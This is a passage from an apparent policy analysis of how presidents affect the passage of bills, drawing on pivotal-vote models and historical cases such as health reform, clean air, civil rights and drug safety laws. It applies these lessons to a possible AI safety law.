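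Lee's companion article, *Agreeing to disagree*, attributes some of the growth in Senate partisanship to an agenda with more of the kinds of issues that had always divided the parties. Mother Jones suggests that causation may also run the other way, with polarization forcing presidents to take more public positions. Presidential initiatives grew from about 15 percent of Senate votes in the early 1980s to 25 percent by around 2010.

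Lee's controls cannot remove every difference between bills. Two science bills may fall into the same category even though one is much more controversial, and the president may choose to promote that one. Presidents may also speak up after a party fight has begun. Her evidence makes it likely that presidential involvement adds to partisanship, but part of the 17-point gap probably reflects differences that existed before the president got involved.

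Survey experiments avoid this problem by attaching a politician's name to a policy at random. Stephen Nicholson, in *Polarizing Cues* (2012), asked people about policies during the 2008 presidential campaign and told some of them that Obama or his Republican opponent, John McCain, supported the policy in question. An endorsement from their own party's candidate did not persuade people, but one from the other party's candidate made them less supportive of the policy. An experiment using Bush's name also moved Democrats against a policy without winning over Republicans.

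In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found people more willing to follow a leader than Nicholson had. Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, particularly strong partisans and those who knew less about politics. The difference between the two sets of findings suggests that the effect on a president's own supporters depends on the president and the issue.

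These experiments measure immediate answers to survey questions, and legislators know far more about a bill than most respondents do. But legislators answer to voters, so if a president's endorsement makes a policy less popular with Democrats, a Democratic senator has a reason to avoid supporting it.

Presidents also seem to change how they speak when they expect to lose in Congress. *Presidential negative partisanship* (Noble 2025) analyzed 27,663 presidential speeches from 1933 to 2024 and counted references to the opposing party, its congressional leaders and its recent presidents. The same president made about 0.21 more such references per 1,000 words under divided than under unified government. The references also became more negative, although the software that rated their tone agreed with Noble's own coding only about two-thirds of the time.

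Obama's first two years provide a closer comparison. In January 2010 Democrats unexpectedly lost the Senate seat that had given them 60 votes. Obama's references to Republicans then nearly tripled, from about 0.3 per 1,000 words, though the start of an election year may account for some of the increase. Noble argues that presidents who speak this way have largely given up on persuading the current Congress and are trying to get a friendlier one elected. Consistent with that explanation, 81 percent of rally speeches mentioned the other party, compared with 28 percent of major addresses. A president may therefore benefit from a speech even if it makes the bill it mentions less likely to pass.

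### When speaking out helps

Presidents are better at drawing attention to an issue than at changing opinions about it. In January 2007, for example, President Bush gave a televised address asking for 21,500 more troops in Iraq. Afterward, more than six in ten Americans supported a congressional resolution against the increase. Nyhan's *The myth of the bully pulpit* uses the episode to make the same distinction. Attention helps a popular bill that committee chairs have neglected, because it makes inaction embarrassing, but it can hurt a proposal that people support only because they haven't thought much about its costs.

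Public campaigning can also strengthen support within the president's party. Brookings' *Going partisan presidential leadership in a polarized political environment* found that presidential visits to a state raised approval among the president's own partisans there and partisan support in Congress, though the effect was modest. Such support is most useful when the party can pass a bill alone.

Suppose the president's party has 52 senators. A tax bill using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, has the support of 47 of them and two senators from the other party. If the president campaigns for it, gains four votes from his own party and loses both from the other, the bill passes with 51. Now suppose a safety bill that needs 60 votes starts with 44 from the president's party and 20 from the opposition. If a similar campaign gains seven votes from his party and loses 14 from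 the opposition, support falls from 64 to 57, and a filibuster can block the bill. The campaign unites the president's party in both cases, but it hurts the safety bill's chances of passing.

Quiet work therefore looks better when a bill needs votes from the other party and the issue has not yet become partisan. Edwards recommends "staying private," which means negotiating a coalition without first taking public positions. A president who has told voters that a provision is essential will find it harder to give that provision up in negotiations. Public campaigns can also provoke organized resistance, as Clinton and Obama found when insurers and business groups spent heavily against their health care plans. An AI bill could face similar spending from companies that object to inspections or fines.

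The evidence for quiet work is weaker than the evidence against public campaigns. Researchers can count speeches and compare polls, but they rarely have a full record of private conversations. Presidents may also negotiate privately on bills that were already easier to pass. And a bill that gets no public attention can die in committee without any legislator losing votes over it. A president might combine the two approaches by saying publicly that Congress should act on AI safety, leaving the bill to sponsors from both parties, and privately telling reluctant legislators that he will sign it.

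AI safety rules are technical and the public debate about them is fairly new, two of the features that Canes-Wrone associates with successful persuasion. That advantage depends on the president's popularity, and it will shrink if the parties adopt opposing positions. Suppose all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported a bill. If Trump's endorsement brought in 12 Republicans but drove away ten Democrats, the bill would have 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed for cloture. If it drove away only five Democrats, the bill would have 63.

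## Why did some bills championed by presidents fail while others passed?

A president's bill can fail even when majorities in both chambers support it, because the few legislators whose votes it still needs prefer current law. Well-known bills have failed despite large majorities, public support or a committed president. Bills that passed usually did so because their supporters made deals with the legislators whose votes they needed, and often with the industries or regions that stood to lose.

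### How a bill with majority support fails

The standard model of these deciding votes comes from *Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. Krehbiel wanted to explain why Congress often keeps a law that most of its members would like to change, even when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. He also wanted to explain why the bills that do pass tend to have wide margins, with votes from both parties.

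The model places every legislator, the president, current law and the proposed bill on one line. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes the order of events. The middle member of the legislature proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator whose vote would complete the 60 for cloture decides whether to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of Congress can override a veto. At each step, people choose either the bill or current law, whichever is closer to what they want.

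In a hypothetical example, AI safety rules fall on a line from 0, meaning no duties for developers, to 100, meaning very strict ones. Current law is at 30, the president is at 80, and the middle member of each chamber is at 60. The 60th senator, counting from the strictest, is at 40.

Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter AI safety rules, current law is at 30 and the president's allies introduce a bill at 60. The 56 senators above the midpoint of 45 prefer the bill. The senator at 40 is 20 points from the bill but only 10 from current law, so that senator votes against cloture, as do those who want even weaker rules. The bill fails because cloture needs 60 votes, even though most members of both chambers support it and the president is waiting to sign it.

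A weaker bill could pass. The senator at 40 will accept a law up to 10 points stricter than that, because it is no worse for that senator than current law. The strictest bill that can survive a filibuster is therefore at 50. In general, if the deciding senator is at *f* and current law is at a lower point *q*, the limit is 2*f* − *q*. The president can get a law at 50 but will get no new law by continuing to ask for 60.

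The room for change depends on how much the deciding senator dislikes current law:

| Current law | Strictest bill the senator at 40 accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | A law at 60, the middle member's first choice |
| 30 | 50 | A law at 50 |
| 45 | Nothing stricter than current law | No change |

When current law is at 45, the senator at 40 already finds it too strict, and the majority will not weaken it. *Why Is Health Reform So Difficult?* (Brady and Kessler, 2010) calls the part of the line where this happens the gridlock region, which runs from 40 to 60 in this example.

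A hostile president makes change harder. A president at 20 would veto the bill at 50. If the 67th senator in line were at 35 and the House would also override, the strictest bill that could survive a veto would be at 40. A friendly president has much less effect. Moving the president from 80 to 100 changes nothing, because the senator at 40 still decides what can pass. A president's advocacy matters only if it moves that senator, changes what will happen if the bill fails, or works through something outside the model.

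Uncertainty also favors current law. Brady and Kessler point out that legislators do not know exactly what a bill will do, how their voters will react, or how far their colleagues would compromise. A cautious senator who slightly prefers the bill to current law may therefore still vote no.

### What a single line leaves out

The model leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending that could be traded for votes. In the model, any member can get an amendment onto the floor, but in practice committee chairs control much of what gets there. Suppose the chair in the example is at 35. The Senate would pass a bill at 50, but the chair prefers current law and can decline to schedule a markup. If three committees share the subject, each of the three chairs can decline to schedule one.

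Parties also split in ways the model does not allow. Factions that want strict rules sometimes reject weak ones, either because they think a partial reform will prevent a full one or because they dislike the method. In the model, they would always take weak rules over nothing. Frances Lee told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that internal divisions accounted for about half of the majority-party failures she and James Curry studied. That share has not changed much since the 1980s, even though each party's members now vote together more often.

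Organized opposition matters most when a few opponents bear large losses. Suppose a rule saves 100 million people $10 each and costs ten companies $50 million each. The public gains $1 billion and the companies lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend heavily on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will call a senator about $10. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

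Finally, presidents have little time to draft bills. *The President's Legislative Agenda* (Pfiffner, 1988) cites Paul Light's figures on presidential proposals between 1960 and 1980. Congress eventually enacted 72 percent of the items introduced in the first three months of a president's first year, but only 25 percent of those introduced from July to September. Presidents may send their easiest proposals first, so delay itself probably explains only part of the gap.

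### Six bills

The seat counts below for 1993 and 2009 come from Brady and Kessler, except for the 60 Senate seats Democrats held from late September 2009 until February 2010. Senate counts include independents who sat with the party.

| Bill | Seats held by the president's party | Who wrote it | Key votes | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton health plan, 1993–94 | House 259, Senate 57 | White House | No vote on passage in either chamber | Abandoned, September 1994 |
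| Affordable Care Act, 2009–10 | House 258, Senate 60, then 59 | Congressional committees and leaders | Senate cloture 60–40; House 219–212 | Law, March 2010 |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1989–90 | House 175, Senate 45 | Administration, then revised in Congress | Senate 89–11; House 401–21 | Law, November 1990 |
| Cap and trade, 2009–10 | House 258, Senate 60, then 59 | House committee leaders | House 219–212; no Senate vote | Dropped before the Senate floor, July 2010 |
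| Civil Rights Act, 1963–64 | House 258, Senate 67 | Kennedy administration, then revised in Congress | Senate cloture 71–29 | Law, July 1964 |
| Background checks, 2013 | House 201, Senate 55 | Two senators, one from each party | Senate 54–46, with 60 needed | Failed on the Senate floor, April 2013 |

### Health care in 1994 and 2010

Clinton and Obama both wanted to insure nearly everyone, and both began with Democratic majorities in Congress. Most of the public initially supported Clinton's plan, but support fell from 71 percent to 43 percent within twelve months, according to *What Happened to Americans' Support for the Clinton Health Plan?* (1995).

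President Clinton's health plan would have required employers to pay much of the cost of their workers' insurance. Most people under 65 would have bought coverage through regional purchasing alliances, and the government would have limited premium increases. The sociologist Paul Starr, who was one of about ten people on the final drafting team, recounts how the White House produced the plan in *What Happened to Health Care Reform?* (1995). A budget fight took up the spring and summer of 1993, and the team had no detailed draft until early summer. After Clinton presented the plan in September, he gave priority to the North American trade agreement.

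Critics blamed the failure of Clinton's health plan on the secrecy of the White House task force, but Starr thinks the bigger mistake was spending time designing the plan when the White House should have been negotiating it. Senator Robert Byrd, a defender of the Senate's rules, had also refused to let health care go into the budget reconciliation bill, so the plan needed 60 votes, three more than the Democrats had.

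Some of Clinton's advisers wanted to start with a large health plan and trade parts of it away later. A compromise seemed possible in 1993, when twenty-three Republican senators, including their leader, Bob Dole, sponsored a bill requiring individuals to buy health insurance, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorsed a requirement for employers. By the spring of 1994 the Chamber had reversed its position and Dole had abandoned the bill. Republicans expected to gain seats in November and had little reason to give Clinton a victory.

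The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, fought the employer requirement hardest. The plan capped small firms' payments at a share of payroll that started at 3.2 percent. Starr says most small firms that already insured their workers would have paid less than before. The federation still opposed the requirement and focused on the districts of undecided committee members.

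In August 1994 George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, offered to drop the premium limits and make the alliances voluntary. He also offered to delay the employer requirement until 2002 and apply it only in states where coverage was still below 95 percent. By then the business lobbies did not want any bill to pass. The House Energy and Commerce Committee never approved one, and in September Mitchell announced that the health reform effort was over.

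Brady and Kessler argue that Clinton's health plan was too far to the left for the conservative Democrats and moderate Republicans who held the deciding votes. That is probably right, but more moderate plans failed too. About 18 senators from both parties proposed one that would have covered 91 or 92 percent of the population. It was close to the deciding senators' views, but it failed because hardly any organized group supported it and the session was almost over. Older people objected to its cuts to Medicare, and unions objected to its new tax on generous health plans.

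Obama's strategy was to study what Clinton had done and do the opposite, according to *Time*. He set broad goals and left Congress to write the health care bill. *A Legislative History of the Affordable Care Act* (Cannan, 2013) describes how the chairs of three House committees agreed in March 2009 to coordinate their drafting, perhaps to avoid the turf fights of Clinton's time. They published a joint draft on 19 June.

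The White House also bargained early with the industries that could most harm the bill. LSE's *The passage of Obamacare is a lesson in how to outmaneuver institutions* (2014) puts the deal with drug makers at $80 billion and the savings hospitals accepted at $155 billion. In exchange for the drug makers' support, the administration gave up the idea of letting the government negotiate drug prices or import cheaper drugs. Insurers agreed to cover people with existing illnesses, and the law would require tens of millions of new customers to buy insurance. New Labor Forum, a labor journal critical of these deals, notes that industry insiders were pleased with the result.

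Insurers paid for advertising against Obama's health care bill. But Reason (2010) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who judged that there was no united campaign to kill it and noted that hospitals and the American Medical Association had endorsed the Senate version. In *Why Obama succeeded and Clinton failed*, Starr tells Pollack that the bill threatened the industry less than Clinton's because it did not limit premiums. Democrats had also agreed on an approach that Massachusetts had already tried.

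No Republican senator would vote for the health care bill, so it needed all 58 Democrats and both independents. Any one of them could therefore demand changes. Joe Lieberman, an independent from Connecticut, opposed a government-run insurance plan, and Senate leaders removed it. The bill cleared its hardest test on 21 December 2009, as the Associated Press's *Health Care bill clears key Senate test* (2009) reported, and the Senate passed it on Christmas Eve.

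In January a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts, which left Democrats with 59 Senate seats. If the House had changed the bill, Senate Republicans could have blocked the new version, so House Democrats passed the Senate's text unchanged. Edward Epstein of CQ reported that 34 Democrats joined all 178 Republicans in voting no. Congress then used a separate reconciliation bill to make the changes the House wanted. Epstein reported that it passed the Senate 56–43.

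Obama's strategy looks wise now, but it did not always. The New Republic's *The Inside Account of Health Care Reform's Triumph* reports that his aides spent a week debating whether to scale back the bill while it was stuck in the Senate Finance Committee. When the effort seemed close to failure in early 2010, The New York Review of Books faulted him for giving Congress too much time and leeway. If Democrats had lost the Massachusetts seat two months earlier, people might now blame his deference to Congress for the failure of health reform.

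### Clean air in 1990 and carbon in 2010

Congress passed the clean air proposal that George H. W. Bush's administration wrote, but the climate change bill failed after Obama again left the drafting to Congress. These outcomes contradict the apparent lesson that bills do better when presidents leave the drafting to Congress.

Bills to control acid rain failed throughout the 1980s. Coal-burning power plants in the Midwest released sulfur dioxide, which came down as acid rain in the Northeast and Canada. Ronald Reagan opposed new controls. Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, represented West Virginia, where miners produced high-sulfur coal. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan chaired the committee that handled air pollution bills and protected the car industry from stricter exhaust limits.

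Two of those obstacles disappeared in 1989. Bush had promised action on clean air during his campaign, and Mitchell, whose home state of Maine suffered from acid rain, succeeded Byrd as majority leader. In July the administration sent Congress a bill to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Power plants would receive allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut more than required could sell its spare allowances to one where cuts were more expensive. The system reduced the total cost and let companies choose their own methods.

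Congress then did more for those who stood to lose. It gave extra allowances to utilities in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, and to plants that installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke and let a plant keep burning local coal. It also authorized $250 million to retrain workers who lost their jobs. Dingell reached a compromise on car exhaust with Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who wanted tighter limits.

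In the Senate, a committee had approved a stricter bill than Bush wanted, but Mitchell did not have the votes to end a filibuster. He spent about a month negotiating privately with senators and administration officials. They agreed on a weaker bill and promised to oppose amendments that would break the agreement. Byrd proposed generous payments to coal miners, and the White House threatened to veto the bill if it included them. His amendment lost 49–50.

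Bush did not have the seats to force a bill through Congress, but he removed the threat of a veto on acid rain controls. While Reagan was president, supporters might have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Under Bush they needed 60 senators, and Republicans could bargain through a president of their own party.

Obama wanted to limit greenhouse gases with the method used for sulfur dioxide, but the costs would have been larger and more widespread. Many power plants had cut sulfur dioxide cheaply by switching to low-sulfur coal. Carbon dioxide came from almost every use of fossil fuel, and no cheap equipment could remove it. A limit would have raised costs for drivers, factories and most users of electricity, particularly in states that mined coal or depended on it.

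Waxman, who had taken the chairmanship from Dingell in 2008, wrote the bill with Edward Markey of Massachusetts. They began with a plan from a coalition of large companies and environmental groups. To gain votes, they agreed to give away about 85 percent of the allowances at first instead of selling them. They also put the Agriculture Department in charge of farm projects that earned credits for reducing emissions, because farmers distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency. Eight House Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it.

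Senators John Kerry and Lieberman tried to find the remaining votes with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. They planned to combine carbon limits with support for nuclear power and more offshore oil drilling. In March 2010 Obama announced new drilling areas on his own, without getting any votes in return. Three weeks later an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the drilling provisions became a reason for some senators to oppose the bill. Graham withdrew within days, complaining that Democratic leaders intended to take up immigration first.

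Obama had another potential source of pressure, because the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to use its power under the existing Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases. In the model, a senator who disliked such regulation more than the bill might have switched to supporting the bill. But in June 2010, 47 senators, including six Democrats, voted to take that power away. The majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on cap and trade the following month.

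The climate and health care bills came before the same Congress under the same president, and both passed the House 219–212, so the size of the Democratic majority cannot explain why only one became law. Every Democratic senator voted for the health care bill, but those from coal and manufacturing states disagreed with the rest on climate policy. The order in which the Senate took up the bills may also have mattered. By the time it turned to climate, unemployment was near 10 percent, Democrats had lost their 60th seat, and many of them had just cast a difficult vote on health care.

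### How much of the Civil Rights Act was Johnson's doing?

The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in employment and in places such as restaurants and hotels. Lyndon Johnson signed it less than eight months after becoming president. He had been an exceptionally effective Senate majority leader, so people often treat the law as proof of what a skilled president can do.

Much of the work on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was under way before Lyndon Johnson took office. John F. Kennedy sent the bill to Congress in June 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on civil rights demonstrators. By the end of October, the House Judiciary Committee had approved a compromise between its Democratic chair, Emanuel Celler, and its senior Republican, William McCulloch of Ohio. McCulloch had insisted that the administration not give up the main provisions later to satisfy the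 Senate.

At the time, the Senate required two-thirds of those voting to end a filibuster, or 67 votes if every member took part. Democrats held exactly 67 seats, but most of those from the South were determined to stop the bill. Forty-four Democrats voted to end the filibuster, so supporters needed 23 of the 33 Republicans.

Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, kept the House civil rights bill away from the Judiciary Committee, whose chair, James Eastland of Mississippi, would have blocked it. Hubert Humphrey led the bill's supporters and negotiated with Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, who wanted limits on federal enforcement. Their agreement kept the bans on discrimination but gave states with their own antidiscrimination laws the first chance to handle complaints. The new employment commission could not sue companies, and the attorney general could sue employers only over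 a pattern of discrimination. On 10 June 1964, 27 Republicans voted for cloture, four more than supporters needed.

Johnson urged Congress to pass the civil rights bill in Kennedy's memory, and he backed a petition that pressured the chair of the House Rules Committee to release it. He pushed a tax cut through the Senate first so that the bill's opponents could not use the tax cut as leverage during the filibuster. He also refused to weaken the core of the bill and encouraged Humphrey to let Dirksen share the credit. Robert Caro's biography of Johnson gives these efforts great weight. Clay Risen's history of the law treats Johnson as one contributor among many and gives more credit to legislators, churches and the civil rights movement.

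*Placing Presidential-Congressional Relations in Context* (Cohen, Bond and Fleisher 2013) reports, as Franklin and Fix do, that Johnson did no better with Congress overall than his circumstances would predict. He could still have been decisive on this one bill.

In 1957, as majority leader, Lyndon Johnson got a civil rights bill through the Senate by removing a broad enforcement power and weakening its protection of voting rights. His skill was presumably much the same in 1964, as president, but by then the civil rights movement had changed public opinion and many more senators were willing to end a filibuster. Some civil rights law would probably have passed under another president, but Johnson's refusal to bargain over the bill's core made supporters less likely to give up the ban on discrimination in restaurants and hotels.

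### Background checks after Newtown

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. Obama, who had just won re-election, asked Congress in January to require background checks on nearly all gun sales. Federal law required them only when the seller was a licensed dealer. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported wider checks.

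Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a conservative Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a compromise on background checks for gun buyers. Both had strong ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, and Manchin had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. Their amendment covered sales at gun shows and through online advertisements but exempted transfers between relatives and friends. To address fears that checks would lead to confiscation, the amendment made it a crime for officials to create a national gun registry. The NRA opposed it anyway and told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings.

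The Senate voted 68–31 to begin debate, but only 54 senators voted for the amendment on 17 April. Four Republicans voted yes, and four Democrats, from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, voted no. Reid supported the amendment but switched his vote to no, a procedural step that let him bring it back later. Even if every Democrat had voted yes, it would have received only 59 votes. A bill that passed the Senate would then have gone to the Republican-controlled House.

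National polls were a poor guide to this vote. They count people equally, whereas each state has two senators, so opinion in Alaska mattered as much as opinion in California. They are also a weak measure of how strongly people feel. Some gun owners chose candidates based on their position on background checks, while many supporters of the checks did not. Mark Begich of Alaska and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, who both faced re-election in 2014 in states that Obama had lost, voted no and still lost their seats.

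Obama's involvement may also have hurt the bill. Toomey said afterward that some Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping the president. That fits Frances Lee's argument that a president's success harms the other party politically. But this is only one senator's explanation, and many Republicans had opposed new gun laws long before Obama took office.

A narrower gun bill passed nine years later. After mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, the Senate voted 65–33, with fifteen Republicans in favor, for a law that added background checks on buyers under 21 but did not require them for most private sales. Senators from both parties negotiated the text while Joe Biden mostly stayed out of the talks. The earlier compromise was also bipartisan, so the 2022 law's narrower scope probably helped more than how it was negotiated.

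### What separated the laws from the failures

The size of the president's party in the Senate does not explain which of these bills passed. Bush got the clean air law with 45 Republican senators, while Clinton failed with 57 Democrats. Popularity does not explain it either, because background checks failed despite far more public support than the Affordable Care Act had. Who writes the first draft also seems to matter little. One of the two bills drafted by the White House became law, as did one of the two drafted in Congress.

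The laws passed after their supporters gave up something specific to reach agreement with the senators they needed. They gave up a government-run insurance plan in 2009, stricter pollution limits in 1990 and some enforcement powers in 1964. Stated that way, the explanation is close to circular, since a bill that passes has by definition satisfied the deciding senators.

The timing of the bargaining is more informative, because an observer can see it before the vote. Celler and McCulloch made their agreement more than seven months before the cloture vote. The health industry deals also came months before the Senate acted, and Mitchell settled with the Bush administration before the clean air bill came to a vote. In 1994, by contrast, Mitchell made his largest concessions on health care about a month before he gave up, and Manchin and Toomey announced their compromise a week before it failed.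 Cap and trade fits this pattern less well, because its sponsors made generous concessions early. Those concessions were meant to win votes in the House, though, and winning the Senate required different ones.

To pass a bill, its supporters had to either compensate organized opponents or outvote them. Utilities and drug makers were willing to drop some of their resistance in return for money, flexibility or protection from something worse. Southern senators in 1964 would not accept any civil rights bill worth passing, so supporters assembled enough votes without them. The NRA would not trade either, and supporters of the 2013 gun bill could not outvote its allies. An AI developer that objects to the cost of inspections may be open to a deal, as utilities were, but one that objects to any government control over its models would be harder to satisfy.

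Six cases can show that a factor is not always necessary or not always enough, but not how much each factor adds, because there are at least as many possible causes as bills and several of them changed together. It is also easy to pick out a turning point in hindsight, since these are famous bills with known outcomes. A January 1995 symposium on the Clinton health plan included people who had taken part in the fight over it. Catholic Health Association's *A Healthcare Reform Postmortem* drew on their accounts and found no single cause of the plan's failure.

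The older successes may be particularly hard to repeat. Cohen and colleagues found that as party-line voting increases, presidents win less often in the Senate, even when their own party controls it. A ten-point rise in the share of party-line votes was associated with a success rate about 2.2 points lower. Johnson and Bush could draw on many senators who regularly voted with the other party, and few senators do that now.

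Even experts who have studied an earlier case closely can misjudge the next one. Brady and Kessler found the conditions of 2009 much like those of 1993 and predicted that a radical change in health care would probably have to wait. Their article is dated April 2010, a month after Obama signed the health care law. They had relied on a ranking that placed Olympia Snowe, a moderate Republican, as the 60th most liberal senator. Massachusetts then filled the late Edward Kennedy's seat with another Democrat, giving Obama's side the 60th vote for four months.

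## How did earlier mandatory safety laws come about?

Congress has usually put binding safety duties on an industry after a disaster or scandal drew attention to a bill it was already considering. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the vehicle safety law of 1966 all passed this way. Jimmy Carter's proposed consumer protection agency and the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 both failed, despite public support from the president, without a comparable event to draw attention to them.

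In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon based his account of how laws come about on interviews with officials and lobbyists who worked on health and transportation. He argued that officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections change who holds power, all largely independently of one another. A law becomes possible during what he called a policy window, when officials are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favorable. The window usually closes quickly, so sponsors without a bill ready may miss it. Kingdon thought presidents could put a subject on the agenda better than anyone else, but could not control which proposals Congress considered or what it finally passed.

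### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company's pharmacist had used a poisonous solvent and checked the product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* reports at least 73 deaths, while the Food and Drug Administration's history, *Part II*, puts the number at over 100. The agency could seize the remaining stock only because the label said "elixir", which meant the product contained alcohol, and it had none.

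Congress had been considering a new drug law since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, describes five years of fighting in committees. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937, and the House passed one in 1936. The 1936 bill failed because the chambers disagreed about which agency should police false advertising.

Franklin Roosevelt approved the drafting and sent Congress one message in support, but he never made the bill a priority. Most newspapers ignored it or covered it briefly, and Cavers suspected that publishers feared losing advertising. He thought they could not have continued to give the bill so little coverage if Roosevelt had given it a good part of the support he gave other New Deal laws.

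Drug and food companies generally expected some law to pass, so they concentrated on limiting it. Makers of patent medicines tried to stop the government from seizing a mislabeled product in several places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted courts to be able to overturn the limits on poison residues.

After the deaths, Congress added to the bill a requirement that companies give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could go ahead if officials did not object within 60 days. Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. The FDA history credits the public outcry with pushing the whole bill through Congress. Cavers gives the disaster a smaller role, because he had seldom doubted that some law would pass. The apple growers' success supports his view, because months after the deaths they still won a special right to challenge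 regulations in court, though negotiators weakened it.

The 1938 safety requirement later helped keep thalidomide off the American market. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate. But the law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing. The American distributor sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants.

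Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill grew out of hearings he began in 1959. It would have limited drug patents to bring down prices, and it required companies to prove that their drugs worked. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for stronger drug laws in March 1962, but in June officials from his administration helped senators weaken the bill without telling Kefauver. Congress seemed ready to block reform or allow only mild measures, according to a reference article from EBSCO.

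In July Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive his bill. The drug's German maker had withdrawn it eight months earlier, so specialists knew about the harm, but most Americans did not. Kennedy then asked for tougher provisions and signed the law on 10 October. It required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and it ended automatic approval when the FDA did not act on an application.

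The drug industry still kept the patent limits out of the law. Greene and Podolsky, in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, note that many of the issues addressed by the provisions Congress cut remain unresolved. Thalidomide had been a failure of safety, but Congress responded by requiring proof of effectiveness, largely because Kefauver's bill already included that requirement.

### Car safety in 1966

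Traffic accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965, but no single crash led to the vehicle safety law. Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on road safety in March 1965. That November, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for designing dangerous cars. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) counts 11 hearings with 46 witnesses over the following months and says they led directly to the Senate bill.

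Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his own proposals on 2 March 1966. A week later General Motors admitted that it had hired investigators to look into Nader. They had questioned his friends and relatives about his private life, and two men had tried to follow him inside a Senate office building. When the staff director of Ribicoff's subcommittee heard about the two men, he told the senator that a strong bill was practically certain to pass. The company's president apologized at a televised hearing, according to *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history (Weingroff, 2021).

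Carmakers had resisted federal standards, but after the hearing they had little support in Congress. Both Senate committees strengthened Johnson's proposals. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76–0, and the House passed a generally stronger version 317–0. At the signing in September, Johnson said that Congress "took my proposals and brought forth these bills", though the final law was tougher than the one he had proposed. A Ford vice president who had represented the manufacturers called the law "constructive legislation".

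### Carter's consumer agency

Carter's proposed office would have argued for consumers before the agencies that regulated food, cars, prices and other matters. It would have had no regulatory power, so the proposal was not a safety law. No disaster had created demand for the office. Its supporters pointed to many smaller harms and to consumers' difficulty in matching business lobbyists.

Legislators had been debating the idea for years. The House passed a similar bill 293–94 in 1974, according to a White House memo, *Consumer Protection Legislation* (Needham, 1975). The next year it passed another by only 208–199. Republican presidents opposed the idea, so some members may have voted yes because they expected the bill to fail anyway.

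Carter announced his support for a new consumer agency in April 1977. He later offered to merge 26 existing consumer offices into it, and the bill would have closed the agency after five years unless Congress renewed it. In *Consumer Agency Legislation*, Carter named Mobil, Montgomery Ward and other companies among more than 100 business supporters. He telephoned undecided members on the day of the vote.

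The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers led the opposition. They presented the agency as more bureaucracy, which Carter himself had complained about in his 1976 campaign. Journalist Haynes Johnson's *A Carter Issue Turns on Him* (1978) reports that House Speaker Tip O'Neill called the lobbying the most extensive he had seen in 25 years. A pollster found that the public favored the agency by two to one.

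The House rejected the bill 189–227 on 8 February 1978. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats, so at least 80 of them must have voted no. Critics blamed Carter's weak legislative staff, his other commitments and Nader's attacks on House members. But support had already collapsed between 1974 and 1975, before Carter took office, so his mistakes don't fully explain the defeat.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

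The cybersecurity bill dealt with a problem much like AI safety. Private companies owned 80 to 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power plants, banks and water systems. The technology changed quickly, and the worst harms officials feared had not yet happened. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains or cut off electricity.

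Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led the Senate's work on the bill. Under the bill, companies and the government would together draft security practices for the most critical systems, and the systems' owners would have to follow them within a set period. The practices would be general principles, leaving companies to choose their own methods. Lieberman had attended his first hearing on the subject in 1998, and the Senate held 33 hearings on it in the 2011–12 Congress.

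Barack Obama supported the bill and said he would issue an executive order if Congress failed to act. Senior military and intelligence officials also lobbied for the bill. The Chamber of Commerce argued that it would bring heavy regulation. Some Republicans preferred a bill that would only make it easier for companies and the government to share information about threats.

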